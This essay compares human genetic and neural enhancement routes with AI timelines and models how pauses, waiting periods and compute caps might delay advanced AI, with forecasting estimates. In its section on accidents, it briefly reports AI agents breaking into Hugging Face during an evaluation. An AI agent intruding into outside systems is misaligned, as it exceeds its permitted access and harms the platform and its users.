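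Researchers usually report accuracy as $R^2$, the share of the differences in test results that a score explains. Siblings have half the genetic variance of the whole population, so a spread of 7.5 points among them implies that genes account for half of the differences in IQ between people. A score that explains a share $R^2$ of all the differences therefore explains a share $2R^2$ of the genetic differences, so $r = \sqrt{2R^2}$. The $R^2$ has to come from comparisons within families, because comparisons between families make scores look more accurate than they are.

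*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay by a blogger, puts the within-family $R^2$ of the best public score for IQ at 4.9% and, based on a large study of siblings, the ceiling for any score of this kind at 14%. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain 3.6 IQ points with the best public score and about 6 with a score at the ceiling.

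Companies claim larger gains. The six-point gain Herasight claims from five embryos would require an $r$ of about 0.69. At that accuracy, it would take about fifteen embryos to gain nine points, which Astral Codex Ten gives as the top of the company's range.

Much of the disagreement concerns noisy tests. The large British database behind many of these scores measured reasoning with 13 questions in a few minutes, and people who retake such a short test often get a different result. Among siblings, the strongest commercial score correlates with that test at about 0.36. Correcting for the test's unreliability, assuming a reliability of about 0.64, raises the correlation with underlying ability to about 0.45. The correction is standard and probably fair, since parents care about ability more than a score on one short test, and it would raise the critic's ceiling too. But outsiders can't check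 how the company built the score, because it keeps the method secret.

| Score | $r$ | Gain from best of five | Gain from best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 1.00 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Best public score, by the critic's figures | 0.31 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| The critic's ceiling | 0.53 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Strongest commercial score, corrected for test error | 0.64 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Accuracy implied by Herasight's claim | 0.69 | 6.0 | 7.9 |

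So Herasight's claim is high but not absurd. The critic is right that nobody could notice the gain in one child, because when a person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the two scores differ by 8 points on average. But in an average over thousands of children, this noise would cancel out and the gain would remain.

Few patients would get the gains in the last column. Gwern points out that the median IVF patient has about five embryos, and that the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. With the best score of 2016, choosing from ten embryos should have added about 3 points, but a model based on two real groups of patients estimated achievable gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points. If the same proportion is lost today, the strongest commercial score would add one or two points for a typical patient.

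The gains are also smaller for people without European ancestry. Most of the variants in a score don't affect intelligence themselves, but people tend to inherit them along with a nearby variant that does. These pairings differ between populations, and researchers have mostly studied people in Britain, the United States and Europe, so the scores work best there. The strongest commercial score kept about 66% of its predictive strength among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, although the East Asian American group was small. At those levels, the 7.3-point gain from ten embryos would fall to between 4 and 5 points.

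IVF accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023, or about 96,000 babies, according to Undark. If each had gained 7.3 IQ points, the average for that year's births would have risen by a fifth of a point. The effect on very high scores would be larger. About 130 of 96,000 ordinary babies would be expected to have an IQ above 145, and a 7.3-point gain across the group would raise that to about 570. This increase matters more than the change in the average if progress depends on a few exceptional people, but it would still add only a few hundred such adults a year, starting two decades from now.

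American law allows all of this, so the small gains there reflect the number of embryos and the quality of the predictions.

### Repeated selection and lab-grown eggs

Choosing from more embryos brings diminishing gains, because the better the best embryo so far, the less likely the next is to beat it. In the critic's simulation, going from one embryo to ten adds about ten months of schooling, and another ten months takes 1,000 embryos. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) cites calculations that moving a trait by one standard deviation (15 points for IQ) would take tens of thousands of embryos per couple.

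Iterated embryo selection, which repeats the selection over several laboratory generations, would avoid this. Shulman and Bostrom thought each cycle might take six months or less. If each round added 7.3 points, five rounds would add about 37 and ten would add 73. These totals are too high because the embryos become more alike as selection continues and the markers become less closely linked to the variants that matter, but even half of either total would far exceed the gain from a single selection.

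The children would also be less closely related to the people raising them. Each round adds more selection, and the laboratory would need many donors at the start to avoid inbreeding. Gwern estimates the cost at $1 million to $100 million. A company could spread that cost over many families only if they accepted embryos that were not really theirs.

The missing technology is a way to grow working human eggs and sperm. In 2014 *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* described it as "making rapid progress". That was true in mice. Science News' *Scientists made human egg cells from skin cells* reports that the researcher Hayashi turned tail cells from two male mice into eggs and sperm, which produced healthy mice that had offspring of their own. Human cells have been much harder to work with. Center for Genetics and Society's *George Church’s lab gets closer to creating human eggs in a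 dish* reports that Church's group got human stem cells about two-thirds of the way through meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm.

ThePrint's *California start-up claims it can turn stem cells into human egg cells* (2026) reports that the Californian company Conception went further on 1 July 2026. It had converted blood cells into stem cells and grown those into miniature ovaries containing early eggs. In the statement reproduced by Human Progress, the company says it still has to grow the eggs to maturity. Until it does, nobody can fertilise one to see whether it makes a healthy embryo.

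Researchers in Oregon have a different method, which Michigan Public's *Scientists create human eggs in the lab, using skin cells* (2025) describes as a way to help women who have no usable eggs of their own. They put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then made the egg discard half of its chromosomes. EMJ's *Human Skin Cells Become Eggs in Lab* reports that the team produced and fertilised 82 eggs, and that just under 9% of the embryos reached the stage at which a clinic could transfer them. Many of the embryos were abnormal. The researchers expect to need at least another decade, according to Discover Magazine's *Turning Skin Cells Into Viable Human Eggs Could be a Milestone*. Another drawback for repeated selection is that the method uses up one donor egg for every egg it makes.

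Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave 2033 as their median date for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells, according to *iterated embryo selection*, an online reference entry. Even after one healthy birth, laboratories would need much more progress to produce a dozen generations without accumulating errors.

### The 2026 embryo-editing experiments

Two teams published studies of base editing in human embryos in 2026. Both kept the embryos in the laboratory, and neither was trying to increase intelligence.

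Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* describes how Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University edited fertilised eggs at two places in the genome. One was PCSK9, a gene that helps control cholesterol. The other was a pair of genes, HBG1 and HBG2, for the fetal form of haemoglobin. The team chose them because scientists already understood them well, and the embryos carried no disease mutation to correct.

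The chromosomes stayed intact, with no large deletions and few small changes. This was the main advance, because ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA and early embryos often repair such cuts badly. Base editing nicks only one strand, and embryos repair nicks effectively, according to *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), a press release from IOCB Prague, the Czech institute that prepared the editors.

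But most of the edited embryos were mosaics. The team thinks that to prevent this, an editor would have to act between five and twelve hours after fertilisation, before the egg copies its DNA and divides. Embryos developed when the researchers injected the editor as a finished protein, but stopped developing when they injected RNA instructions for making it.

Kathy Niakan's team used base editing to learn what a gene called NANOG does in human embryos. According to the University of Cambridge, embryos with the gene disabled could no longer form the cells that become the body, though they could still form those that become the placenta and yolk sac. Base editing also carried a much lower risk of chromosome errors than ordinary CRISPR. In mice, losing NANOG damages the yolk sac too, so the gene works somewhat differently in the two species. Methods for growing eggs in the lab may likewise not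 transfer smoothly from mice to people.

A clinic would need to know the share of embryos in which every cell carried the intended change and no other changes, but neither institution's announcement gives that figure. Štěpán Jeřábek, first author of the Columbia study, says many important safety questions remain, and Cambridge asks for extensive safety testing and broad public support before any clinical use.

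Critics think the Columbia work made editing look closer than it is. Krishanu Saha, a biomedical engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that he would not call it a breakthrough. In The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, Emily Packard Dawson and Lainie Friedman Ross object that the team did not use the most sensitive method for detecting unintended edits, so there may be more of them than it reported. They also object that the team publicised the work before peer review. The study has since been peer reviewed and published in *Nature*, but the concern about detection remains.

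They also note that Nucleus is paying for the next phase. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, called the work "a gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements". Egli replied that his team had found toxicity, which nobody could justify without a medical need. His reply is persuasive on the technical question, because an experiment that changed two well-known sites and produced mostly mosaic embryos is very far from one that could raise intelligence.

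### Why intelligence is a harder target than a disease

Correcting a single-gene disease requires one edit that doctors already know will work. Some common diseases may also be fairly easy targets. Visscher and colleagues calculate that editing ten variants could cut the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease from 6% to 0.1%, provided that the variants cause the disease. The reduction is so large because a few rare variants, which almost everybody lacks, give strong protection.

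Nobody has found variants like that for intelligence. In notes on embryo editing, Gwern uses the strongest result from a 2015 study of fluid intelligence, a variant worth about half an IQ point. About half of the copies in the population are already the better version, so editing an embryo without checking which version it has would gain about a quarter of a point on average. Sixty edits with that average gain would add 15 points, but the next variants on the list are weaker, so reaching 15 points would take more than sixty.

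A clinic would struggle to check which edits an embryo needs before making them. It has to introduce the gene editor within hours of fertilisation, but it can't take cells for testing until days later. It would therefore have to make every edit in every embryo, even edits the embryo didn't need.

A larger problem is that most of the known variants are only markers. Selection works perfectly well with markers, because an embryo that inherited the marker probably inherited the cause as well. Changing a marker does nothing, or does something nobody expected. If only one in five of the sixty targets were a true cause, the 15 points would shrink to 3, while the embryo would still run the risks of all sixty edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of doing unintended damage, the chance of avoiding damage altogether would be

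$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55.$$

Visscher and colleagues also worry about variants that affect several traits. A variant that lowers the risk of one disease may raise the risk of another, and natural selection tends to keep variants with large effects rare, which suggests that many of them do harm. They think editing tens or hundreds of causal variants could become technically possible in about thirty years, but may never be practical. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, which sells genetic tests for embryos as an alternative to editing, says in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away".

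Thirty years may prove too long, because AI systems could speed up the search for causal variants. They can't speed up childhood.

### What an implant would have to deliver

The fastest implant in the studies described earlier let a paralysed person communicate at 78 words a minute, or 13 bits a second if a word carries roughly ten bits of information. At the same ten bits a word, ordinary speech, at about 150 words a minute, carries 25 bits a second, and silent reading, at about 240 words a minute, takes in 40. An implant that only matched these rates would give a healthy person nothing they couldn't already get by speaking and reading.

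To enhance someone's abilities, an implant would probably have to send information into the brain faster than reading does, in a form the brain can use. That would mean reaching many more neurons. A device with 1,000 electrodes that each detect about five neurons reaches 5,000. One per cent of the neurons in the cortex is 160 million, about 32,000 times as many. If engineers doubled the number every two years, they would reach 160 million in thirty years. Nobody knows whether 1% is the right target, since a small, well-placed device might improve memory or attention with far fewer neurons.

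Regulation explains little of this gap. The FDA's first refusal delayed Neuralink by about a year, and China has since approved an implant for sale, but there is still no sign that enhancement is close. If healthy volunteers could freely get implants, researchers would learn somewhat faster which signals help. They would still need better electrodes and a much better understanding of how the brain stores knowledge.

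### What the bans may have cost

The case against this reasoning is that it takes today's technology as given. Nuclear engineers stopped learning to build reactors more cheaply once they stopped building them, and embryologists may have missed out on similar learning. If thousands of scientists had spent the past thirty years on embryo editing, mosaicism might be solved by now.

Some evidence suggests that biology would be ahead without the bans. The long-standing ban on federal money for embryo research covers most ways of testing a lab-grown egg or an edited embryo. Egli's team relied instead on a Czech institute, a Korean fund, a private stem-cell foundation and Genomic Prediction. Komor says that a "gentleman's agreement" also limited embryo editing in American universities. Saha argues that real evidence of safety comes from births and years of follow-up, and no one can collect that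 evidence where starting a pregnancy with such an embryo is illegal.

*How to Make Superbabies*, a plan for large-scale embryo editing by the co-founders of a company in the field, makes the boldest version of this argument. It claims that mainstream science has neglected the subject so badly that an enthusiastic amateur can do groundbreaking work. If that is true, a little more freedom and money could bring quick progress. But neglected fields often look easy to newcomers who have not yet reached the hard problems.

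Several facts suggest that the bans delayed biology by years rather than decades. Researchers in China have used base editing on embryos since 2017, and mosaicism was still a problem in 2026. The search for variants that affect intelligence depends on the DNA and test results of adults, which no law on embryos restricts. The editing tools came from well-funded work on bacteria and on treatments for patients. Perhaps the bans delayed everything by ten years. Without them, repeated selection might have produced its first adults around 2050 instead of 2060, which would still be far too late to compete with the AI of 2026.

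Human cloning is the best counterexample. It requires no knowledge of which genes matter, because it copies a person who is already exceptional. Gwern estimates that clones of the most able people might score three to four standard deviations above average. If doctors had begun soon after Dolly the sheep, the first clones would now be in their twenties. But the technique probably wasn't ready. Scientists didn't clone monkeys by Dolly's method until 2018, even though taboos about human cloning hadn't stopped them from trying. Cloning would also have produced more very clever people, but none cleverer than their donors.

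The bans have most clearly harmed people who have no interest in enhancement, such as couples who would pass a serious disease to every embryo.

### Slowing AI so that people can catch up

Some people want to make humans more intelligent before advanced AI arrives. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who hopes that a more intelligent generation could help humanity survive AI, told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world". His non-profit, the Berkeley Genomics Project, promotes human genetic engineering and held its 2025 conference partly to introduce investors to companies and scientists to entrepreneurs. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants AI development stopped and more research into making people smarter.

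This plan can succeed only if the pause lasts until the enhanced children grow up. The table uses the estimates above and assumes everything works on schedule.

| Method | What has to happen first | First twenty-year-olds | Years from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting once, with today's scores | Nothing, as companies already sell them | 2047 | 21 |
| Selecting over twelve rounds | A birth from lab-grown eggs in 2033, then six years of selection | 2060 | 34 |
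| Editing tens or hundreds of variants | Thirty years of progress from 2025 | 2076 | 50 |

These people would then need several years of training before they could contribute to research. The quickest method offers the smallest gain, a few IQ points for each child born through IVF. The methods that might produce extraordinary minds need a pause of more than thirty years.

Nothing proposed so far comes close. Anthropic's delay of its next model lasts six weeks. Matthew Barnett thought even ten years of legal restraint had at most an even chance of happening. A pause of 21 years would also have to stop research into training methods. At the slowest rate of progress in the estimates described earlier, threefold a year, the computing power needed to build a given system would fall by a factor of

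$$3^{21} \approx 10^{10},$$

or ten billion. The trend would surely break down before then, but a limit on the size of training runs would be meaningless long before the first selected child left school.

Even without an enhanced generation, a 21-year pause would give today's researchers 21 more years to work on AI safety, and that time might easily be worth more than a few hundred extra people with very high scores. The enhanced researchers might also choose to build more powerful AI instead, as Bostrom's remark about smarter computer scientists implies. Supporters can answer that only exceptional minds can solve some problems, however long ordinary ones work on them. The history of mathematics gives that view some support, but it doesn't show how much smarter people would need to be to make advanced AI safe.

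A shorter pause could help only if enhancement worked on adults. An implant or drug that made today's researchers noticeably smarter would produce results within a few years, because no one would have to wait for children to grow up. Adult enhancement would suit the plan best of all the biological methods, but it is also the one for which scientists have the least idea what to build.

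## How to put political resistance into a forecast

Whether any biological method could still arrive before AI depends partly on how long politics might delay AI, so a forecaster needs to express political resistance as a number. This number can be the probability that somebody stops a technology before a certain date, or how many years resistance delays it. Probabilities suit a question about one technology, while delays work better for comparing several.

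### Multiplying probabilities

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability that AI would do nearly all valuable work by 2043, at no more than the cost of human labor. They listed ten things that would have to go right, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these probabilities.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Estimated chance |
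|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| The world makes enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Early AGIs don't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
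| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying so many is almost bound to give a low answer, but they defend each estimate.

On regulation, they noted that people leave some technologies unused because of safety fears or taboos, such as nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s and human germline editing since about 2017. They expected pressure for regulation to grow as thinking machines became cheaper and people feared for their jobs. But they thought the economic benefits would probably outweigh this pressure, and guessed a 70% chance that regulation would not stall AI.

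Germline editing is a poor basis for that guess, because He Jiankui's twins were born a year after the supposed stop and few others could have repeated the experiment. The 70% is best read as a judgement about AI, since the other technologies show only that restraint does happen.

Regulation hardly changes their estimate. Removing that factor raises the probability only from 0.40% to 0.57%, because the five technical steps alone reduce it to about 1%. If those steps were certain, the remaining factors would give 38%, and removing regulation would raise that to 54%. Political risk therefore changes a forecast by far more percentage points when the technology works.

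In December 2026 the technical estimates look much too low. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI will probably become able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The 16% for cost also looks too low now. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought an AGI would probably need computing power within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, which they put at $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second. A leading model now runs on a few chips, and ten H100s perform about $10^{16}$ operations a second, just within four orders of magnitude of their estimate for the brain. A 0.4% chance is no longer believable, although AI could still miss their definition in 2043 because it includes physical work by robots.

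Faster progress also changes the political factor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AGI to arrive close to the 2043 deadline if it arrived at all, so a delay of a few years could have made it miss the deadline. If AGI is technically ready in 2028, regulation would have to delay it by about fifteen years to have the same effect. A single probability for political resistance can't capture this difference, because the delay needed depends on how much time is left before the deadline.

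### Adding up delays

Counting in years avoids that problem. A route's arrival date $A$ is the date when the technology would be ready without political resistance, $T$, plus the political delay $D$ and the time it takes to have an effect, $E$:

$$A = T + D + E$$

For a fair comparison, "arrival" has to mean the same thing for every route. Here it means that the route has produced researchers, human or machine, who are clearly better than today's best. A biological method comes first only if

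$$D_{\text{AI}} > (T_{\text{bio}} - T_{\text{AI}}) + D_{\text{bio}} + (E_{\text{bio}} - E_{\text{AI}}).$$

The numbers below are illustrative. The technical dates for biology follow the rough estimates for lab-grown eggs, large-scale editing and electrodes, and the political delays are guesses. Each genetic method takes 21 years to have an effect, including conception and pregnancy.

| Route | $T$ | $D$ | $E$ | Arrival | Delay AI would need |
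|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scaling | 2028 | 0 | 1 | 2029 | – |
| Selecting embryos once | 2026 | 0 | 21 | 2047 | 18 years |
| Brain implants | 2056 | 5 | 2 | 2063 | 34 years |
| Selecting over many rounds | 2039 | 5 | 21 | 2065 | 36 years |
| Editing many variants | 2055 | 10 | 21 | 2086 | 57 years |

Selecting once would rarely produce such a researcher, but it shows the earliest date at which any genetic method could have an adult effect.

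Of the 36 years for repeated selection, 20 come from the extra time children need to grow up, 11 from the gap between the technical dates, and 5 from politics. Legalising everything would therefore shorten the required delay to AI by only 5 years.

Each input changes the answer year for year, so the one that matters most is the one with the widest plausible range.

| Input for repeated selection | Plausible range | Delay AI would need |
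|---|---|---|
| Technical date for biology | 2035 to 2070 | 32 to 67 years |
| Political delay for biology | 0 to 15 years | 31 to 46 years |
| Technical date for AI | 2027 to 2040 | 37 to 24 years |
| Time for biology to take effect | 17 to 26 years | 32 to 41 years |

The assumed date when the biological route becomes technically feasible affects the forecast most, shifting it by 35 years. A forecaster with limited time should therefore read about lab-grown eggs before fertility law.

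A forecaster can turn the required delay back into a probability, starting from Matthew Barnett's 10% to 50% chance of a legal pause longer than ten years. If $q$ is that chance, and a pause that has lasted ten years is as likely to last another ten as it was to last the first ten, then

$$P(D_{\text{AI}} > t) = q^{t/10}.$$

The chance of a 36-year delay is about 1% if $q$ is 30% and about 8% if $q$ is 50%. The formula may underestimate the chance of long pauses, because a rule that has lasted twenty years has often become a habit, as the bans on heritable editing have. But AI remains well ahead under nearly every plausible input.

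### How much delay current proposals would cause

Nobody has measured how much any restraint has postponed advanced AI. The available figures come from models, mostly those of the AI Futures Project.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues, though Lifland thinks the estimate may be slightly too low.

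He expects more from a waiting period, during which a company can't use a new model to help build the next one. Dario Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own.

| Restraint | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one model's pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
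| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |
| At most 15% of computing power for improving AI's capabilities | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The proposal in the last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). A company would log what its chips do, publish the totals and let an independent auditor check them. It would then move computing power from improving its models to serving customers and doing safety research. In the proposal's example, the company initially uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities, so the 15% cap would be a severe cut.

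The waiting periods and the cap would also have to work as planned. The 60–90-day estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions Lifland describes as generous. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) concludes that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. The difference is small enough that political feasibility should decide between them.

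These estimates deserve some caution because Lifland and his colleagues want a pause, which gives them a reason to think weak measures achieve little. Their model's forecasts were also far off in November. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland's group had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration that large by then at less than 4%.

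ronbodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) gives a later date, February 2029, for AI able to outperform experts at nearly everything, because it assumes that AI is slow to learn which research results will prove useful outside the laboratory. Under the AI Futures Project's assumption about that skill, the same model gives June 2027. The twenty-month difference matters greatly for planning safety research, but it barely changes the comparison with biology.

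The group's most ambitious plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even if governments carried it out perfectly, children selected today would only be in their early teens by then.

### What the simple models leave out

The formula has one political delay for each route, but the world has many governments. Suppose the leading country stops for $d$ years while a rival that is $L$ years behind continues. Suppose too that the rival loses $s$ years because it has less to copy. The world's delay is then

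$$\min(d,\; L+s).$$

If the United States stopped for five years, China was one year behind, and China lost another year, the world would gain only two years. The AI Futures Project thinks China would lose some time ($s > 0$), because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that a lead measured in months understates America's advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and computing power can increasingly do the work of researchers. The argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed.

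The date of the next birth from heritable genome editing depends on the most permissive country with a competent clinic. But a few such births would not make a population noticeably more intelligent, so the laws of large countries matter more for forecasting that effect.

Political delay can also grow as a technology improves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says he became convinced of the need to slow down over the previous few months, partly because AI has progressed much faster since the summer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted this kind of reaction. But fast progress also leaves less time for the reaction to become law.

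Accidents work in a similar way. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation that METR later investigated. No federal limit on training followed. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends lobbying Washington for a pause only after an incident roughly ten times as severe. Suppose that each year brings a 20% chance of such an incident, and that each incident has a 25% chance of leading to a binding limit. The yearly chance of a limit is then 5%, and the chance of getting one within $n$ years is

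$$1 - 0.95^n.$$

If opponents have a 5% chance each year of stopping a technology, they have about a 10% chance of stopping it within two years and a 64% chance within twenty. Advanced AI may take only a couple of years to mature, which would give its opponents far fewer chances to stop it than a technology that takes twenty. Forecasters who estimate the political delay without considering when the technology will be ready will miss this difference.

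A pause would also deprive biologists of more capable AI. If that AI would have shortened the search for the genetic variants that affect intelligence, delaying it also delays $T_{\text{bio}}$ and lengthens the required pause.

Finally, money and talent might move from a blocked route to an open one, so a ban on embryo editing could speed up AI. There seems to be no evidence that this has happened. The clearest movement is in the other direction, with people who made fortunes in technology investing in reproduction. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, a critic's account, Brian Armstrong has invested in the embryo-testing company Orchid and gathered scientists who support heritable editing. Another investor in his circle was considering starting an embryo-editing company.

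The amounts of money are also too unequal for a large effect on AI. Preventive's $30 million equals about an hour and a quarter of Amazon's planned capital spending in 2026. Some gene-editing researchers may have moved to treatments for patients instead. Undark notes that the first CRISPR-based therapy won FDA approval in 2023. But that work had patients and customers waiting, so it would have attracted researchers even without a ban on editing embryos.

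### What forecasting platforms expect

For ten years, people have been making predictions about gene-edited babies on forecasting websites, which score their probability estimates against what happens. Their forecasts of the first births have been poor.

Metaculus' *By 2020, will an implanted human embryo with artificially edited DNA* (2016) asked whether a pregnancy with an edited embryo would lead to a birth. Forecasters gave it a 30% chance, and the question closed at the start of October 2018, just before the twins from He Jiankui's work were born. A 30% forecast can be reasonable even when the event happens, but a later forecast on Good Judgment Open is harder to excuse. *Between 22 February and 31 December 2019, how many CRISPR gene-edited babies* (2019) told forecasters that He's work had reportedly led to another pregnancy, which was continuing in late January. They still gave a 97%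 chance of no births, and there was one.

Perhaps many of them reasoned that nearly everybody condemned the practice. But one determined person is enough to make a first birth happen, and here the pregnancy had already begun. For such questions, a forecaster should consider the most willing person with the necessary skills, because average opinion is little help in predicting what that person will do.

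Forecasts of gene-edited births are very uncertain. In July 2025, the median forecast for the end of 2029 on Metaculus' *How many gene-edited babies will have been born worldwide* (2019) was about 41 babies, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from about 5 to 1,135. By November, the median had fallen to about 35.

Metaculus' *Will gene editing of human embryos for therapeutic purposes be officially approved* covers approval by any country before 2035. Its forecast rose from 60% in November 2025 to 80% in August 2026, but only 11 people had taken part, so a few enthusiasts could account for the rise. The question is also only about treatment, and a country could approve that while forbidding enhancement.

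Forecasters were more accurate about voluntary limits to AI. In June 2025, on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), they gave a 2.5% chance that one of these companies would announce a pause in all training above a certain size before 2026. None did. Anthropic's delay came eleven months after the deadline and was much narrower than the question required.

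On federal law, a related forecast on the page for Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025) gave a 35% chance of mandatory safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. The forecast dates from September 2025, more than a year before the midterm elections.

AI may soon make forecasts of this kind easier to produce. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. It lists conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges. The political factor in a chain of probabilities is also conditional, so for now a forecaster shouldn't leave it entirely to AI.

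### Events that should change a forecast

An event should change a forecast only to the extent that it is surprising. The table lists observable events for each route and whether each event should move the route's forecast arrival earlier or later.

| Route | Event | Arrival moves |
|---|---|---|
| Heritable genome editing | Congress drops the appropriations rider | Earlier |
| | A country explicitly permits clinical use | Earlier |
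| | Laboratories edit embryos without mosaicism | Earlier, by improving the technology |
| | An edited child is born with serious harm | Later |
| Embryo selection | Lab-grown human eggs mature and produce healthy embryos | Much earlier for repeated selection |
| | Britain adds polygenic scoring to its permitted tests | Slightly earlier |
| Brain implants | A regulator allows a trial of memory enhancement in healthy people | Earlier |
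| | A government adopts a moratorium on non-medical implants | Later |
| AI scaling | Congress limits training or requires long waiting periods | Later |
| | Anthropic extends its pause beyond January | Slightly later |
| | The United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres | Later, perhaps by years |

The House has already voted to keep the rider on heritable editing, so renewing the rider should hardly change anyone's forecast. Removing it would make the lawful birth of a gene-edited baby in the United States more likely, but companies would still need laboratory results. In KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025), Hank Greely explains that researchers would have to edit many embryos, check how well the edits worked and watch the embryos grow for 14 days or longer.

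A permissive country would have a larger effect, because it would give every company a place to operate. South Africa is worth watching, since its consultation has begun and Donrich Thaldar's constitutional argument could reach a court. Most of Europe is less likely to change soon. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has welcomed a 2022 clarification that Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention covers research as well as treatment.

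For AI, the first test comes in January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. An extension would postpone advanced AI only slightly, but it would show that the company's standards can delay it longer than it first planned.

The new Congress also meets in January, with Democrats in control of both houses. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Hearings alone should change the forecast little. A committee vote for a bill that could block training would be much more informative. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei asking for such a power.

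Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that the United States will adopt a binding limit on AI training before 2029. A congressional committee then approves a bill to impose one, and the forecaster thinks this vote is three times as likely if a limit is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, so the probability becomes 25%. It should not go much higher until the bill has passed both houses, because President Trump could veto it.

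Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is likely to have less effect. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A company could satisfy all of these and still train a larger model. A forecaster should therefore check whether the final text limits training and includes a way to verify that limit, and whether the United States and China have both signed.
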